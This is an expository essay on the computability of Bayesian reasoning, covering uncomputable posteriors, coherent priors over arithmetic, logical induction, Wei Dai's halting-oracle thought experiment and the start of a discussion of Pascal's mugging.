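In the theorem's construction, the reasoner sees X and has to infer n. No algorithm computes the posterior for n on any set of values of X whose probability is above 5/6.

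In this version, each program has a fifth of the prior probability of the one before, and C is 1 with probability 1/3 instead of 1/2. If program n never halts, every value of X is equally likely. If it halts, values where the digit copied from C is 0 are 4/3 as likely as if it didn't, and values where that digit is 1 are 2/3 as likely.

To find the posterior for any program, the reasoner must divide by the overall likelihood of X, which averages over all programs. Apart from a constant factor, this average is a₀ + a₁/5 + a₂/25 + ..., where aₙ is 3 if program n never halts, and 4 or 2 if it does, depending on the copied digit. The base-5 digits of this sum therefore show which programs halt. The 4s and 2s require a biased bit. If the bit were fair, every value of X would be equally likely under every program, so X would provide no information about n, and the posterior would equal the computable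 prior. The toy construction can use a fair bit because the reasoner already knows n.

Ackerman, Freer and Roy also smooth this construction so that the posterior is continuous everywhere and has no sharp corners. The posterior is still uncomputable, so discontinuities and sharp corners aren't the cause.

The difficulty is in reasoning backwards from the data. *Computable Random Variables and Conditioning* (2021) shows that, given a rule for how one quantity depends on another, an algorithm can compute the first from the second. But in general, no algorithm can find such a rule from a joint distribution.

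*On computability and disintegration* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2015) shows that when there is a unique continuous posterior, computing it is exactly as hard as finding the limit of an arbitrary convergent sequence. An algorithm could convert a solution to either problem into a solution to the other. Conditioning on smaller and smaller intervals produces approximations that converge to the posterior, but no general method can determine how close they are. The universal prior's forecasts are also only limit-computable, but that prior is itself uncomputable.

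### When the posterior is computable

Ordinary statistical models usually avoid this problem. Ackerman, Freer and Roy prove that conditioning is computable when the evidence takes one of a list of separate values, each with positive probability, and an algorithm can identify which value was observed. One method is to draw repeatedly from the prior and keep only the draws that match the evidence. *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (2024) gives an explicit formula for a similar case, in which the evidence shows which of a list of non-overlapping regions contains the outcome. The posterior expectation of any quantity is its average over that region.

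Exact real-valued evidence also causes no difficulty if it has a positive, bounded and computable density, a function that gives how likely each value of the evidence is, relative to other values, under each hypothesis. Bayes' rule then works with densities in place of probabilities. The toy construction has a density too. If program n never halts, the density is 1 everywhere. If the program halts, the density is 2 where digit h matches C and 0 elsewhere. Bayes' rule gives the right posterior, but no algorithm can calculate this density for every n. Saad's recent work provides a version of Bayes' rule for a large class of probabilistic programs, including ones with loops and branches, but such a formula yields an algorithm only if we can compute the quantities in it.

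Suppose the reasoner makes a noisy measurement of X, observing X plus a random error. If the error is independent of everything else and has a bounded, computable density, the posterior given the measurement is computable, even if the posterior given X itself is not.

In the toy construction, suppose the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.001. Changing digit h changes X by 2^-h, so the error hides the later digits. For measurements between 0.01 and 0.99, the greatest effect that halting can have on the posterior for C is roughly as follows:

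| Step at which program n halts | Largest possible shift of the posterior from 1/2 |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.004 |
| 11 | Less than one part in a billion |

An algorithm can therefore run program n for 10 steps. If the program halts in that time, the algorithm calculates the posterior from the known value of h. Otherwise it answers 1/2, which is correct to within one part in a billion whether or not the program halts later. Running the program for longer gives any precision we want.

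Some kinds of noise leave the posterior uncomputable. Suppose each digit of X has an independent 10% chance of being flipped before the reasoner sees it. The posterior for C is then 10% or 90% if program n halts and 50% if it doesn't, so calculating it would still solve the halting problem. This noise affects all digits equally, whereas the theorem's additive noise blurs late digits almost completely.

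We also can't calculate the noise-free posterior by assuming less and less noise. The noisy posteriors converge to it, but Ackerman, Freer and Roy point out that no algorithm can compute how little noise is needed for a requested accuracy. In the toy construction, the error would have to be small compared with 2^-h, and we can't calculate an upper limit on h.

Saad objects that adding noise that isn't really there also alters the model and the conclusions drawn from it. In one example, a number is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and its square is exactly 4. By symmetry, the number is equally likely to be 2 or −2, but a common way of combining probabilities and densities gives each a "probability" of 2. To avoid such failures, some software makes users pretend they measured the square with a small error.

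### What this means for real reasoners

Real reasoners observe only finitely many digits. A ruler reading of 3.14 centimetres, rounded to two decimal places, means the length is between 3.135 and 3.145, and that range has positive probability under any ordinary prior for lengths. If the prior over possible observations is computable, the posterior after each observation is computable too. In the toy construction, someone who has read a million digits only has to run program n for a million steps.

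The theorem is therefore a weaker objection to conditionalization than it may appear. Lopez-Wild leaves open which rule should replace conditionalization where it can't be computed, but when evidence arrives digit by digit, a reasoner can conditionalize on the digits read so far. This requires no new rule, and in the toy construction the reasoner eventually reaches the ideal answer.

The reasoner loses the ability to calculate how far the current posterior is from the one that the complete evidence would support. Before the reasoner knows which program was chosen, the chance that a digit after the kth will settle the value of C is the chance that the program halts after step k. This chance falls towards zero as k grows, but no algorithm can calculate how quickly, for the same reason that no algorithm can calculate the total probability of the programs that halt.

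The same limit affects decisions about whether to gather more evidence. Suppose the reasoner knows n and will win $100 for guessing C correctly. Learning all of X would raise the expected winnings from $50 to $100 if program n halts, and would add nothing if it doesn't. So a reasoner with a computable prior can be unable to calculate the value of further investigation, even though every posterior along the way is computable.

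Updating can also be impractical when the posterior is computable. A one-way function is easy to calculate but hard to reverse. If a reasoner sees the output of such a function applied to a random 1,000-bit string, the posterior over strings is computable, because one could try all 2^1000 of them. But Ackerman, Freer and Roy note that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, even drawing a random sample from this kind of posterior is infeasible.

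## Priors over mathematical statements

A reasoner with beliefs about mathematics can't always find a coherent prior that an algorithm can calculate, because coherence depends on which statements follow from which, and no algorithm can decide that in general. This problem doesn't arise when predicting binary sequences, where the uniform prior, for example, is both coherent and computable.

The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 to illustrate the difficulty. If this claim is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A coherent reasoner must then be as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without having calculated the digit.

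Philosophers call this demand logical omniscience, because it requires a reasoner to know every consequence of the axioms. The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950. The betting argument for coherence has the same problem. If a reasoner is 10% confident that the digit is a 7, a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can offer a bet that the reasoner will accept and is certain to lose. Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that this standard is implausibly strong, because the bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't.

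Scientists also learn from logical discoveries. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity, but it became strong evidence for the theory once physicists found that the theory explained it. A logically omniscient reasoner would have known from the start what the theory implied, so this discovery could not have changed its beliefs.

### Why no coherent prior over arithmetic is computable

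Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A prior over its sentences is coherent if it meets three conditions:

1. Every theorem of PA has probability 1.
2. Every sentence that PA refutes has probability 0.
3. If PA proves that A and B are not both true, the probability of "A or B" is P(A) + P(B).

Suppose that PA is consistent and that some algorithm calculates a coherent prior P. We can then use P to build a list of sentences. Go through all the sentences of arithmetic in order, and let K be the conjunction of those kept so far. For the next sentence A,

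P(K and A) + P(K and not A) = P(K)

At least one of the two terms on the left is half of P(K) or more. An algorithm can calculate both with increasing precision until one of them is certain to exceed a third of P(K), then keep A or its negation accordingly. The threshold is below a half because, as in Putnam's argument, approximations can't settle an exact tie. After n steps, the kept sentences together have a probability above 3^-n, and so never zero.

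The list is complete, because for every sentence it contains either that sentence or its negation. It is also consistent with PA, because PA cannot refute a conjunction with positive probability. An algorithm can decide whether any given sentence is on the list. Kurt Gödel and J. Barkley Rosser proved in the 1930s that no list has all three properties.

A diagonal argument shows why. Suppose a program D takes a number n and outputs 1 if the list contains the sentence "program n, given n, outputs 0", and outputs 0 otherwise. Let d be D's own number, and suppose D is run on d. If the list contains "program d, given d, outputs 0", D outputs 1. If the list contains the negation, D outputs 0. Either way, the list is wrong about the output of a computation that halts. PA proves the correct output, because a proof can follow the computation step by step, so the list is inconsistent with PA.

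The result depends on how much the language can express. An algorithm can decide every sentence of arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, so a computable prior can give each truth probability 1 and each falsehood probability 0. A computable prior can also do this for any finite set of sentences by using a table, as with the halting prior.

The argument that a rational prior must be computable assumes that a rational reasoner has some coherent prior, but the proof shows that no reasoner limited to algorithms can have one over arithmetic. Anyone who holds that "ought" implies "can" must therefore stop requiring full coherence about arithmetic.

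### Gaifman's condition

Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that the coherent priors for a theory are exactly the probability distributions over its complete, consistent extensions. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many such extensions, so it has many coherent priors. All of them are uncomputable, and they differ in how they treat generalizations.

Gaifman proposed that the probability of "every number has property F" should equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n numbers all have it. This seems modest, since a reasoner who is certain that each number has the property should be certain that they all do. But coherence alone doesn't require it, because some extensions of PA are true only of structures that contain "non-standard" numbers beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the generalization could fail for one of those.

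Over PA, this condition leaves only one coherent prior, the one that gives every true sentence probability 1. PA can prove or refute any sentence without quantifiers, such as 2 + 3 = 5, so a coherent prior gives it probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. If every number has a property F and each instance has probability 1, the condition gives the generalization probability 1 too. If some number lacks F, that instance has probability 0, and so does the generalization. Repeating these steps covers sentences with any number of quantifiers. A theorem of Alfred Tarski implies that no formula of arithmetic can define this prior, so it is much further from computable than the universal prior.

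In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther study Gaifman's condition in a richer language. They assign probabilities to interpretations, which fix what the symbols mean and therefore which sentences are true. A sentence's probability is the total probability of the interpretations that make it true. They show that Gaifman's condition is compatible with the Cournot condition, which requires a probability above zero for every sentence that could be true, by constructing a prior that meets both. Garrabrant and colleagues note that this prior has no computable approximation.

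### Demski's sampling prior

Abram Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) describes a coherent prior that an algorithm can approximate. A random process picks sentences one at a time, with shorter sentences more likely, and accepts each as true unless it contradicts those already accepted. The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that this process accepts it. The prior is limit-computable, because an algorithm can accept a sentence provisionally and revise its estimates if it later finds a contradiction.

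If the process starts from the axioms of PA, this prior violates Gaifman's condition. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't refute the sentence "PA is inconsistent", so the process has some chance of picking and accepting it first. The probability that PA is consistent is therefore below 1. But for each n, PA proves that no PA proof of n or fewer symbols ends in a contradiction, so every instance of the generalization "no PA proof ends in a contradiction" has probability 1.

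*All Mathematicians are Trollable* describes another problem, which arises when a reasoner updates a prior on theorems as others prove them. Someone who chooses which theorems to prove can push a computable reasoner's probability for a sentence up or down at will. Learning that A implies B lowers the probability of A and raises that of B. Suppose A and B are independent and each has probability 1/2. Learning that A implies B rules out the case where A is true and B is false, so A falls to 1/3 and B rises to 2/3. If A turns out to have ten such consequences, all independent, the odds against A become 1,024 to 1.

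*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes Sam Eisenstat's way of avoiding this. His prior uses a sampling process like Demski's but rejects only sentences that conflict under the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The reasoner treats the theorems it learns as the first sentences the process picked. Any sentence that doesn't yet conflict with them still has at least its original chance of being picked next, so its probability can't fall below that chance. Eisenstat's method also converges to a coherent prior.

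### The theorem of Sawin and Demski

Will Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 that improving a prior like Demski's until it learns true generalizations, as Gaifman wanted, has a drawback. Their theorem concerns Π1 and Π2 sentences. A Π1 sentence is a claim about every number that we can check one number at a time, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A Π2 sentence is a claim that for every number there is another with some checkable relation to it. An example is the twin prime conjecture that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2.

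Suppose an algorithm gives each sentence A a probability Pₙ(A) on day n, and these probabilities meet three conditions:

1. They converge for every sentence.
2. They converge to 1 for every true Π1 sentence.
3. If they converge to 1 for one sentence, they converge to 0 for any sentence that PA proves incompatible with it.

If an algorithm's probabilities converge to a coherent limit that assigns 1 to every true Π1 sentence, that limit must assign 0 to some true Π2 sentence. Let Pₙ(χ) be the probability the algorithm gives a sentence χ on day n. Gödel's method of self-reference provides a χ equivalent to "for every k, there is a day n after day k on which Pₙ(χ) is below 1/k". Suppose χ is false. Then for some k, Pₙ(χ) is at least 1/k on every day after day k. This is a true Π1 sentence, since we can check any day by running the algorithm, so its probability converges to 1. But it is incompatible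 with χ, so the probability of χ must converge to 0, which contradicts its staying at or above 1/k. Therefore χ is true, which means that its probability drops below 1/k on some day after day k, for every k. Since that probability converges, its limit must be 0.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, hosted the workshop where the result originated and published the report the following year. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), the conclusion is that some short, true Π2 statements have arbitrarily low limiting probabilities.

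Garrabrant and colleagues describe the theorem as a conflict between computable approximation, Gaifman's condition, weak coherence and non-dogmatism (avoiding extreme beliefs without proof). The theorem is informative only if non-dogmatism means that no true sentence ends up at probability 0. If it means that no unproved sentence ends up at 0 or 1, non-dogmatism conflicts with Gaifman's condition whether or not the reasoner is computable, because that condition assigns probability 1 to the unprovable claim that PA is consistent.

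### A market in mathematical claims

Garrabrant and colleagues drop Gaifman's condition and require coherence only in the limit. Their reasoner, a logical inductor, publishes a price for every sentence each day. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems. For example, by day n it might have found every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

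Traders buy and sell at these prices. Each trader is a program that must produce its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. A trader's wealth can be calculated under each way of marking sentences true or false that is compatible with the theorems proved so far. The trader exploits the market if, over time, these possible values never fall below some fixed level but have no upper limit. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy a share every day and gain 50 cents on each one after the proof appeared.

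A trader can also profit from sentences that PA never settles. Suppose it buys 10 shares of A at 20 cents and 10 shares of B at 30 cents, spending $5. If PA then proves "A or B", the shares are together worth at least $10, even if PA never proves either one individually.

The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. This weakens the betting argument's demand, since it protects a reasoner only against bookmakers with limited computing power. The central theorem is that an algorithm can meet the criterion:

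1. List all the polynomial-time traders, and make versions of each that can lose at most $1, $2, $3 and so on.
2. Combine all the versions into one fund, giving trader k with a loss limit of b dollars a weight of 2^-(k+b). The weighted loss limits add up to $2, so if any trader could exploit the market, the fund could too.
3. On each day n, search for prices at which the fund's trades can gain at most 2^-n dollars, whichever sentences are true.

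The fund's total gains then stay below $1, so it can't exploit the market, and neither can any trader in it.

Because the trades depend on the prices, the search in the third step could fail if every trader were allowed. For example, a trader could buy the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents" whenever its price is below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, making a profit at any price. The criterion therefore allows only traders whose orders change continuously with the price. Between a price at which such a trader buys and one at which it sells, there must be a price at which it does neither. A fixed-point theorem extends this to many sentences at once, and the algorithm tries combinations of fractions as prices until it finds one that is close enough.

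The criterion also rules out a polynomial-time logical inductor, so a logical inductor, like the speed priors, can't belong to the class of algorithms it succeeds against. If a polynomial-time inductor existed, a trader could calculate its day n price for the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents" and so find out whether the sentence was true. The trader would then gain at least 50 cents per share.

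### What a logical inductor learns

Every price converges, because if a price kept swinging forever, a trader could profit by buying low and selling high. The limiting prices are limit-computable, but they are not computable because they form a coherent prior over arithmetic. They are 1 for theorems of PA, 0 for sentences that PA refutes, and strictly between 0 and 1 for all other sentences.

The limiting prices can also serve as a prior over binary sequences if the language includes symbols that the axioms don't mention, each standing for one observation. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this prior dominates the universal prior, but not vice versa. We can't get the same result by encoding sentences as binary digits and conditioning the universal prior on PA's axioms one by one. The universal prior gives the complete, consistent extensions of PA a total probability of zero, so its forecasts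 may go wrong as we condition on more axioms.

Demski's prior is also coherent and limit-computable. The main advantage of logical induction is that it can reach good beliefs before proofs are found. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA can't prove this in general. For each n, PA can prove "given n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" by running the program, which may take an enormous time. Even so, a logical inductor's price for the nth of these sentences on day n converges to 1. If it kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof, and gain more than 5 cents.

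A logical inductor learns frequencies in a similar way. If no efficient strategy can predict certain remote digits of π, the prices for claims that those digits are 7s converge to 10 cents. If exactly one of several claims must be true, the sum of their prices converges to $1, even before anyone can tell which one is true.

Losing Gaifman's condition matters less than it might seem, because the reasoner still comes to trust PA's consistency within any computable bound on proof length. The price of "PA is consistent" never converges to $1, but for any computable function f, the day-n price of "no PA proof of f(n) or fewer symbols ends in a contradiction" does.

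### No guarantee for any particular day

These results describe what eventually happens, so they don't restrict the prices on any given day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that we could set every price to zero on day 23 and still have a logical inductor. They also note that a reasoner on day 17 might give "A and B" a probability of 0.12 and B a probability of 0.01, which would make the conditional probability of A given B equal to 12. Their definition therefore caps conditional probabilities at 1.

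We also can't compute how long to wait before prices are reliable. Suppose an algorithm could take any sentence and margin and compute a day after which the sentence's price would always be within that margin of $1 if the sentence were a theorem of PA. We could then decide whether any sentence was a theorem by running two searches side by side. One would look for a proof, and the other would try smaller and smaller margins, looking for a price outside the margin after the computed day. One of them would always succeed, because the price of a sentence that isn't a theorem converges to something below $1. But no algorithm can decide which sentences are theorems of PA.

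A computable sequence of belief states, one for each day, replaces the prior. None of these states is fully coherent, because a computable state that was fully coherent would contradict the proof about PA. In the published algorithm, each state assigns positive probability to only finitely many sentences, so infinitely many theorems have probability 0 on any given day.

The reasoner calculates new prices from the theorems proved so far, the traders and past prices, rather than by conditionalizing on its previous state. Some features of Bayesian updating return in the long run. For instance, the current price of a sentence comes to match the reasoner's expectation of its future price. And conditioning a logical inductor on a new axiom produces a logical inductor for the extended theory.

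Logical induction shows that a computable reasoner can meet a demanding standard for beliefs about mathematics without being logically omniscient. But we can't use this standard to judge whether anyone is reasoning well today, because any finite sequence of probabilities, however foolish, could be the start of a logical inductor's history. A norm for real reasoners would also need to limit the errors they may make within a given time.

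### Later work on bounded reasoning

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, describes it as a partial solution. According to the original paper, the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't decide which questions are worth thinking about.

*On Learning to Prove* (2019) keeps Bayesian updating and relaxes coherence in a different way. It assigns probabilities to a set of mutually exclusive and exhaustive possibilities described by the logician Jaakko Hintikka. Two logically equivalent statements can still receive different probabilities, so a reasoner can be uncertain about whether they are equivalent. The reasoner could in principle learn these beliefs by playing a game about whether statements are consistent. But the memory required grows faster than exponentially with how deeply statements nest "for all" and "there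 exists", so this too is mainly a theoretical model.

Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended the approach from beliefs to decisions in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces a series of choices, which may include bets on remote digits of π. Efficient algorithms each recommend an option and predict its reward. A rational agent must keep testing each algorithm and follow those whose recommendations yield the predicted reward. Such an agent learns to value a bet on unpredictable digits at its average payoff, without needing a coherent prior over arithmetic.

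## Whether a prior over computable worlds can cope with an uncomputable one

Every hypothesis in the universal prior is a program, so the prior has no hypothesis for a world whose laws no program can compute. This limitation is separate from the prior's own uncomputability. Nearly all the biases covered by Laplace's computable prior are uncomputable numbers, and the halting prior is uncomputable even though every sequence it covers is easy to continue. Someone with unlimited computing power could calculate the universal prior exactly and would still have no hypothesis for an uncomputable world.

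The universal prior allows for uncomputable data. One of its hypotheses is that the data come from a fair coin, which almost certainly produces a sequence that no algorithm could generate. But the prior gives each particular uncomputable sequence a probability of zero, so an agent who starts with it can't come to believe in an uncomputable rule that fixes every symbol. Schervish remarked that the statistician's limits need not apply to nature, so such a rule might exist.

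### Wei Dai's black box

The best-known challenge based on this possibility is a thought experiment in Dai's (2005) mailing-list post *is induction unformalizable?*. Aliens tell us that some laws of physics are uncomputable and offer to sell us sealed boxes that solve the halting problem, answering one question an hour. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find no mistakes. Many people are ready to buy, but an AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids it. The AI reasons with the universal prior, so it gives halting oracles a probability of zero and attributes the correct answers to chance. Dai concludes that the universal prior doesn't fully capture what we mean by induction, because some observations could convince us that uncomputable phenomena exist.

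Suppose the scientists ask about all programs in numbered order and write a 1 for each that halts and a 0 for each that doesn't. A true oracle's answers would form an infinite sequence that no program can generate. A prior over computable worlds gives that sequence a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

Besides chance, an ordinary program could also explain the right answers. A commenter on *polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity*, an online discussion of a similar case, points out that for any finite set of halting questions, some program gives the right answers. It could look them up in a giant table.

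A much shorter program can do the same. It contains the number of programs among the first million that halt, and it runs all million in parallel until that many have halted, then reports that the others never will. The number takes 20 bits, so the universal prior's total log loss on the first million answers is at most 20 bits plus the length of some fixed instructions. For the first billion answers, the number takes 30 bits. The universal prior therefore forecasts the oracle's answers well, even though each program it relies on eventually gives a wrong answer.

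Finney (2005), in *Re: is induction unformalizable?*, asked how well anyone could test such a box. The aliens might, for example, have a fast algorithm for all problems whose solutions are easy to check. Dai suggested testing the box on hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, that are built around a known solution. We could ask whether a program that stops only if it finds a shorter route than the known one will halt, and we would know without running it that the right answer is no.

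But any such test is a finite computation, and another commenter in the gamma-ray discussion argues that a longer finite computation could always pass it. A person who concludes that the box is a true oracle must therefore rely partly on a prior preference for "it answers every halting question correctly" over "it answers correctly up to some enormous limit". The universal prior includes only the second kind of hypothesis.

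### Forecasting as well as any computable person

The main reply to Dai is that the universal prior can predict well without containing the true theory of the world. When Dai restated his challenge on another mailing list (*Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, 2009), Yudkowsky answered that the prior's purpose is to compete with every computable forecasting method. If a person's reasoning is computable, it is among the prior's hypotheses, even when the person is reasoning about uncomputable things. The prior's total log loss then exceeds the person's by at most a constant, whatever is inside the box. Dai agreed that a computable person could not beat the universal prior at prediction.

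Sterkenburg compares this kind of defence to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's attempt to justify induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody could prove induction would succeed, but hoped to show that it would succeed if any method could.

The universal prior can also learn to use the box. In the gamma-ray discussion, aliens sell us a sheet of paper with a thousand binary digits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. These digits have no pattern that a program could exploit. We check the first few, and they match. One commenter claims that the universal prior would still give the next digit only a 50% chance of matching, while we would become more confident with each success.

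This is wrong if the reasoner has seen the sheet, because the digits on it are then part of the data. Suppose two programs both treat the sheet's digits as coin tosses. The first treats our later results as coin tosses too, and loses one bit on each. The second copies them from the sheet and loses nothing. If the second program is 30 bits longer, the two are equally probable after 30 successful checks, and after 40 the second is about 1,000 times as probable. The rule "later checks agree with the sheet" is computable even though the digits come from an uncomputable number. In the same way, a reasoner can learn to trust the black box's answers. A reasoner can learn the copying rule with any computable prior that gives it positive weight, so the universal prior isn't required.

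The guarantee depends on the person having the same data as the reasoner who uses the universal prior. Dai asked what would happen if someone extended their own mind with uncomputable physics. If that person privately consults a box that gives uncomputable answers, their forecasts may be uncomputable, and the reasoner's forecasts may fall behind theirs without limit. If the reasoner also sees every answer from the box, the person's method is again an algorithm applied to shared data, and the guarantee holds again.

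The constant may also be very large. If the shortest program for someone's whole way of forecasting is a billion bits long, the guarantee allows the universal prior to lose a billion bits more than that person does. At one question an hour, it could treat every answer as a coin toss for about 114,000 years and still satisfy the guarantee. It would probably do far better, because it can learn the short copying rule without imitating a whole person. But the rule's length depends on the universal machine, and we can choose a machine that makes it as long as we like.

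### A coin with an uncomputable bias

A coin whose bias is an uncomputable number causes even less trouble. The universal prior has no hypothesis with exactly that bias, but Rathmanner and Hutter note that the computable values are dense, meaning that some computable bias is as close as we like to any given bias. The usual convergence results assume a computable source, but Rathmanner and Hutter say this assumption can be relaxed.

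Laplace's rule shows why this works for coins. After n tosses with s ones, its log loss is log₂(n+1) bits plus log₂ of the number of length-n sequences with s ones. Someone who knows the true bias gives all those sequences the same probability, and these probabilities can't sum to more than 1, so that person's log loss is at least the second term. Laplace's rule therefore loses at most log₂(n+1) bits more, which is less than 20 bits over a million tosses.

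The universal prior dominates Laplace's prior, so its total loss exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most a constant. Its extra loss per toss, compared with a forecaster who knows the bias, falls towards zero for every bias, computable or not. Even if the bias were h, the sum over halting programs that no algorithm can compute, knowing it would improve forecasts little.

### Belief about the box

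After enough correct answers, the universal prior may give the next one a 99.99% chance of being right, but it still gives zero probability to the box being an oracle that answers every question correctly forever. Similarly, after any run of 1s, Laplace's rule gives probability 1 to a 0 eventually appearing.

Commenters in the gamma-ray discussion disagree about whether this matters. One prefers to say that the universal prior has beliefs only about future observations, not about the outside world. Another objects that every digit on the aliens' sheet is either right or wrong, including those we will never verify, so if they are all right, we have a more accurate belief than the universal prior does, even if we can't use it to win bets. A third replies that a program can contain theories about abstract things such as halting oracles, so the universal prior can favour programs that have such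 beliefs.

The third reply doesn't give the reasoner the missing belief. A program that includes the statement "this box is an oracle" and forecasts accordingly may gain a lot of weight, but that weight measures how well the program forecasts, not how probable the statement is. If another program made identical forecasts but included the statement that the box is a very large computer, conditionalization would never change the two programs' relative weights.

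The difference can affect decisions when someone cares about things they will never observe. Suppose colonists are leaving for a place from which no news will return. We can send them with the box or with a safe but less useful machine, and we will never learn which choice was better. If they take the box, they will ask it one question a day forever. It would give them a better life if it never fails, but a single wrong answer would kill them. Someone who is 99.9% sure that the box is an oracle may send it. A reasoner who applies the universal prior to the box's answers must be certain that it will eventually fail, so they will send the safe machine however many answers they have checked.

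### Bets that log loss does not cover

Dai also argued that someone using the universal prior can do worse than a computable person in games whose results everyone observes. In one game, players score a point for each symbol they guess correctly. An opponent with a halting oracle works out which symbol the universal prior makes more probable and always writes the other. A player who guesses using the prior is therefore always wrong, while a player who always guesses 0 is right infinitely often. Yudkowsky replied that the prior's forecasts would approach 50%, so it would lose only a finite number of bits compared with treating the symbols as fair coin tosses. He asked for an example that didn't need a more powerful adversary.

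Dai's next game uses the busy beaver numbers. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states can take before halting when it starts on a blank tape. It grows faster than any computable function. The sequence is BB(1) 1s, then a 0, then BB(2) 1s, then a 0, then BB(4) 1s, then a 0, and so on. A bet on 0 pays $1 if the next symbol is a 0, and a bet on 1 pays 2^-100 dollars whatever happens. Someone who knows the pattern should always bet on 1 after the first few runs of 1s, because the runs become so long that the tiny payments add up to far more than $1 before the next 0.

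A player with the universal prior bets on 0 whenever the prior gives it a probability above 2^-100. This happens at points that are easy to describe from the earlier runs, such as when the current run reaches twice the length of the last. Later runs never end at such points, because their lengths take more than 100 bits to describe. The player loses 2^-100 dollars each time, so the total loss grows without limit over infinitely many runs.

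The example shows that a bound on log loss doesn't guarantee success at every bet. It is weaker evidence that believing in uncomputable worlds is useful, because a player who has never heard of busy beavers and always bets on 1 does just as well. Dai points out more generally that a person can sometimes prove that one option has a higher expected value than another without being able to calculate either value. For example, someone could reason with a probability of 1/BB(100) even though they couldn't write it as a decimal.

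### Priors over richer languages

We could give halting oracles a positive probability by allowing hypotheses that aren't programs. Dai first considered replacing ordinary computers with machines that have a halting oracle. But a prior based on those machines gives zero probability to a box that solves their own halting problem, and a prior based on any more powerful type of machine has the same limitation.

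He had earlier proposed using descriptions in the language of set theory, which can express almost all of mathematics. If the language has n symbols, a description of length l adds n^-l to the probability of whatever it describes. A halting oracle has a short description in this language, so it gets a positive probability. However, a device that could determine whether any given statement of set theory is true would still get zero, because the language can't describe it. By Tarski's theorem, no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences, because it could then form a sentence that is true exactly when it isn't true. Dai (2012), in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, makes the same argument about second-order logic, which can make general claims about properties as well as individual things.

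A commenter on that post suggested that zero might be the right probability, because we could ask the device whether it will answer "no" to this very question. Dai replied that his device only judges sentences of the logic, and the logic can't describe the device. The device therefore doesn't have to answer the paradoxical question.

Marchal (2005) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought the black box revealed a flaw in one way of formalizing induction but didn't show that induction can't be formalized. Dai's later argument applies to any well-defined prior P over whole numbers. There is a smallest number to which P gives a probability below some extremely small value. This description of the number is short, so a prior that favours things with short descriptions should give it a much higher probability. The argument resembles Berry's paradox about "the smallest number that cannot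 be described in fewer than thirteen words", a phrase that describes the number in twelve.

One objection is that the description includes the definition of P, so it isn't short if P is complicated. Another is that the description may not tell us how to calculate the number. Dai answered the second by asking how we could rule out uncomputable physics that would let someone build a device to find the number and show it to us.

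He also gave a version that relies on dominance instead of short descriptions. In a simplified form, for each n we find the first number to which P gives a probability below 1/10^(10^n). A new prior gives that number a probability of at least 3^-n and distributes the rest in proportion to P. For n = 3, the new prior gives at least 1/27 to a number to which P gives less than 10^-1000. The ratio between the two probabilities grows without limit as n increases, so P doesn't dominate the new prior. We may need a richer language to define the new prior than to define P, but we can repeat the construction in that language. This repeats the diagonal argument with "definable" in place of "computable".

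Richer languages also make a prior harder to use. In the set-theoretic prior, the description "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1" must add its weight to either 0 or 1. The standard axioms can neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, so nobody knows which number should get the weight. Dai regards this as another case of uncertainty about mathematics and hopes a general theory of such uncertainty would cover it.

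Demski pointed out in the 2009 discussion that anyone who uses such a prior will have to approximate it with an algorithm. The resulting forecasts are computable, so the universal prior would match them to within a constant. He still hoped that a richer prior would have other advantages, such as explicitly recognising a halting oracle given enough evidence. Adding the oracle to the universal prior as one more hypothesis with a small positive weight would achieve that much, but the new prior would still give zero probability to a box that solved the halting problem for machines with oracles.

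## Priors adjusted by hand to block extreme conclusions

A hard-coded prior is one that a designer builds into a machine, rather than one the machine learns or chooses. If the prior leads to a bad conclusion in one kind of case, the designer may apply a local patch, changing the prior to correct that conclusion. Adding a halting oracle to the universal prior is a local patch that raises a probability from zero. A more widely debated patch lowers probabilities to stop a reasoner from acting on tiny chances of enormous gains or losses.

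*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) explains why a designer would need to settle this in advance. A person who calculates their way to an absurd conclusion can ignore it, but "An AI is its code," so a program that strictly follows its prior has no other standard for identifying the conclusion as absurd.

### Pascal's mugging

In Yudkowsky's example, a stranger says that our world is a computer simulation and that he has powers from outside it. He threatens to use those powers to simulate and kill an enormous number of people unless you give him $5. In a later version, he offers to save people who already exist in other simulations.

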